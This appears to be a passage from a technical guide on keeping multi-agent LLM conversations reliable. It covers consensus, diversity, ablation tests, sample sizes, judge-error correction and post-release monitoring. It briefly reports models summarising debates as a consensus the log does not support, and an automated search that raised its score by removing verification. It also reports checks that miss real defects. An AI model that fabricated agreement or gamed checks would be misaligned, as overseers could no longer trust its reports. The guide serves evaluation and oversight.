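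Letting test results override the panel solves only part of the problem. When the partial tests could do this after the discussion, they changed three verdicts, two of them wrongly. In both cases, the program must have passed the partial tests but failed the full set. A failed test should therefore block the work, but passing a partial test shouldn't be enough to approve it.

Models can stop disagreeing even when they don't see one another's views. Just asking them to take a second look produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. A developer should therefore run the outside check and record who disagreed before the agents discuss or reconsider their answers.

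Ending a debate as soon as everyone agrees is also risky. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the accuracy of answers from debates that stopped this way ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%.

A shared record can preserve an agreement that never happened. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) found that models summarising a debate tend to describe a smooth consensus that the log doesn't support. Most people in the study found the invented consensus more fluent, but in critical situations over 75% preferred a report that openly stated the failure to agree. The software should have each claimed agreement checked against the log before it saves a summary to the record.

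### The cost to variety

Anchors hold a conversation close to a reference, which is a drawback when agents are supposed to explore. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 1,000 proposals for each way of organising the group. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least variety, with a Vendi Score of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups of junior researchers without a leader, which produced the most. A model judge gave the experts' proposals a somewhat higher average mark, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

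When agents worked as equals, those with senior roles produced more varied proposals than juniors did. The narrowing therefore seems to come from combining expert roles with a hierarchy, so making every agent a junior researcher isn't necessarily the answer. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven helped little, raising the Vendi Score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Having agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's preserved more variety, as did splitting them into subgroups. A developer can therefore show agents the goal and any hard limits throughout, but open the shared record only after they have written their first drafts. Most outside checks can wait until the agents start choosing among their ideas.

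### Studies that compare anchors side by side

Few studies vary several anchors in the same conversations. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, had three small models play a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussing land use for ten rounds. The researchers changed how strongly the prompts emphasised each agent's role, the earlier conversation, or documents retrieved for that agent. The study's novelty score is higher when an agent repeats less of its previous message.

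| What the prompt emphasised | Messages with a rebuttal | Messages using the documents | Novelty, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equally | 28% | 10% | 0.43 |
| The role | 45% | 5% | 0.26 |
| The earlier conversation | 28% | 12% | 0.47 |
| The documents | 28% | 30% | 0.30 |

Emphasising the documents tripled their use but made the agents more repetitive. Emphasising the role led to more arguments, more repetition and less evidence. A test that measured only one of these effects would therefore miss some of the drawbacks.

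Other studies removed one part of a system at a time:

- In *MemGuard* (2026), which tests stored memory for agents, success fell most without the upkeep that deals with duplicate, outdated and conflicting entries.
- In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent that gave reminders only when they seemed useful did better than one that gave them at every step.
- *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that the value of private notes depended on the model. They helped when a model used them for planning, but Gemma 4 mostly wrote one-line summaries of information it was about to receive anyway.

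These results suggest what to test first, but the last one is a reason not to assume that they carry over to another model.

### The simulated results in "Agent Drift"

*Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath, tests three remedies separately and together. The first summarises old interactions every 50 turns. The second sends work to the more stable agents and resets those that have drifted. The third adds examples of the agents' early behaviour to their prompts. The table gives the Agent Stability Index, where 1 is perfect stability.

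| Remedy | Index after 200 interactions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Summaries | 0.81 |
| Routing and resets | 0.84 |
| Early examples | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.89 |

The combination also used 23% more computation and took 9% longer.

All these figures come from simulation. The paper's methods section describes 847 workflows modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, with the right answers set by the simulation's parameters. A later section mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observations over 18 months, which could suggest that the systems were deployed. The results follow from Rath's assumptions about drift, so they are not evidence that the remedies work on real agents.

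Even in the simulation, it isn't clear that all three remedies are necessary. Together they beat the best single remedy by only 0.03, and Rath never tested them in pairs. With real agents, the summaries might do harm, since *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) names repeated summarising as a main cause of drift in what agents remember.

The index can give high scores to agents that are wrong. It compares agents with their first 20 interactions, so a mistake they made from the start counts as stability. It also rises when more decisions are unanimous or nearly so, even if they are wrong. All the wrong verdicts that Shu's panel still gave after three rounds were unanimous, so each would have counted towards stability.

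### Testing with and without the anchors

A developer who has chosen a combination should run the same tasks with no anchors, with all of them, and then with all but one, leaving out a different anchor each time. With four anchors, that makes six conditions. The developer should keep everything else the same and hide each conversation's condition from the judge.

Removing an anchor shows what it adds to the others, which may be less than what it does alone. Suppose a fare check and a reviewer would each catch the false age limit in the bus guide. The error gets through only if the developer removes both, so removing one at a time makes each look useless. If two anchors look useless, the developer should test removing them together before giving up either.

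The test must also measure the quality of the finished work. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an automated search for better agent teams scored each design as 1/(1 + number of failures). One design removed the verification agent. A team that never verifies anything can't have verification failures, but this team's performance fell.

### How many conversations the test needs

The number of conversations needed in each condition is approximately

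n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two conditions. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

For a fall in echoing from 33% to 9%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.0819)/0.0576 ≈ 41.2

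so the test needs 42 conversations in each condition. A fall from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300, because the small difference in the denominator is squared.

Planning for 42 conversations per condition would be optimistic, because the formula is only approximate for such small samples and an exact test needs around 50. The 33% and the 9% also come from different sets of models, so the effect on any one model may be smaller. Detecting a fall from 20% to 9% would take 157 conversations per condition. Removing a single anchor may change the rate even less, and detecting a rise from 9% to 15% would take about 460 per condition.

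The formula assumes the conversations are independent. If the agents in a run influence one another, the run counts as one observation, however many messages it contains. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found large differences between runs with identical rules, so a single run per condition provides very little evidence.

Most developers couldn't afford 42 three-day runs of a software team for each condition, but they can test short stretches that contain a risky moment, such as the first request after a summary that might have dropped a rule.

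### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall. Its specificity is the share of sound conversations it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports failures in 12% of conversations, the true rate is about

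(0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.85 ≈ 8.2%

In 1,000 conversations with 82 real failures, this judge would find about 74 and raise about 46 false alarms, which makes 120 reports.

The correction is only as accurate as the labels used to estimate it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge was right on 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. With 94 negative cases, the specificity could plausibly lie between 0.91 and 0.99, so an observed rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate between about 4% and 13%.

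Judge errors also increase the number of conversations needed, because they blur the difference between conditions. With the 0.90 and 0.95 judge, detecting the fall from 33% to 9% takes 63 conversations per condition instead of 42. For the fall from 2% to 1%, the number rises from about 2,300 to about 12,800, so checking for rare failures by hand or with a program may be the only practical option.

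The judge's error rates may differ between conditions. For example, an anchor could make the remaining failures harder to spot. The developer should label conversations from each condition and correct each condition's failure rate separately.

### After release

An anchor can stop working while the conversation still looks normal.

| Anchor | Signs that it has stopped working |
|---|---|
| Restated goals and roles | Agents break a rule that is in their context, or the reminder contains an old version |
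| Agreed meanings | Spot checks find more contradictions or more neutral answers |
| Shared record | Agents cite outdated versions or no longer reread the record |
| Outside sources | The check never rejects anything, or someone has changed the test |
| Correction among agents | Challenges stop, or every vote is unanimous |
| People | Approvals take seconds and refusals become rare |

Several of these signs consist of nothing being reported, which could also mean that all is well. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic check failed none of 100 test conversations, although human review found 23 defects in them. The judge model had often recorded problems, including a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations, but its notes had no effect because the check responded only to crashes and a few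 fixed rules. The correction formula can't help when the observed rate is zero, because there is nothing to scale up.

Planting known errors at regular intervals, and removing them before they reach users, shows whether a check that reports few errors still works. If the check caught 80% of errors before release, it should miss about four of 20 planted errors. It would miss nine or more by chance only about 1% of the time, so nine misses are a good reason to pause the agents and investigate.

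When a measure varies from day to day, the developer can reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row. *Agent Drift* sets its alarm to go off when an index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. That threshold comes from a simulation, so the developer should set one based on their own test runs.

Some changes call for a new test even if nothing looks wrong. These include a new kind of task, more agents, longer runs than the original test covered, and any change to the instructions, tools, permissions or outside sources. If only the fare table's format has changed, testing the fare check is enough. A new model for the agents calls for the full test, because it may have different habits. A new model for the judge calls for fresh human labels, because the old ones don't show how weak the new judge is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*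 (2026) warns that a correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.
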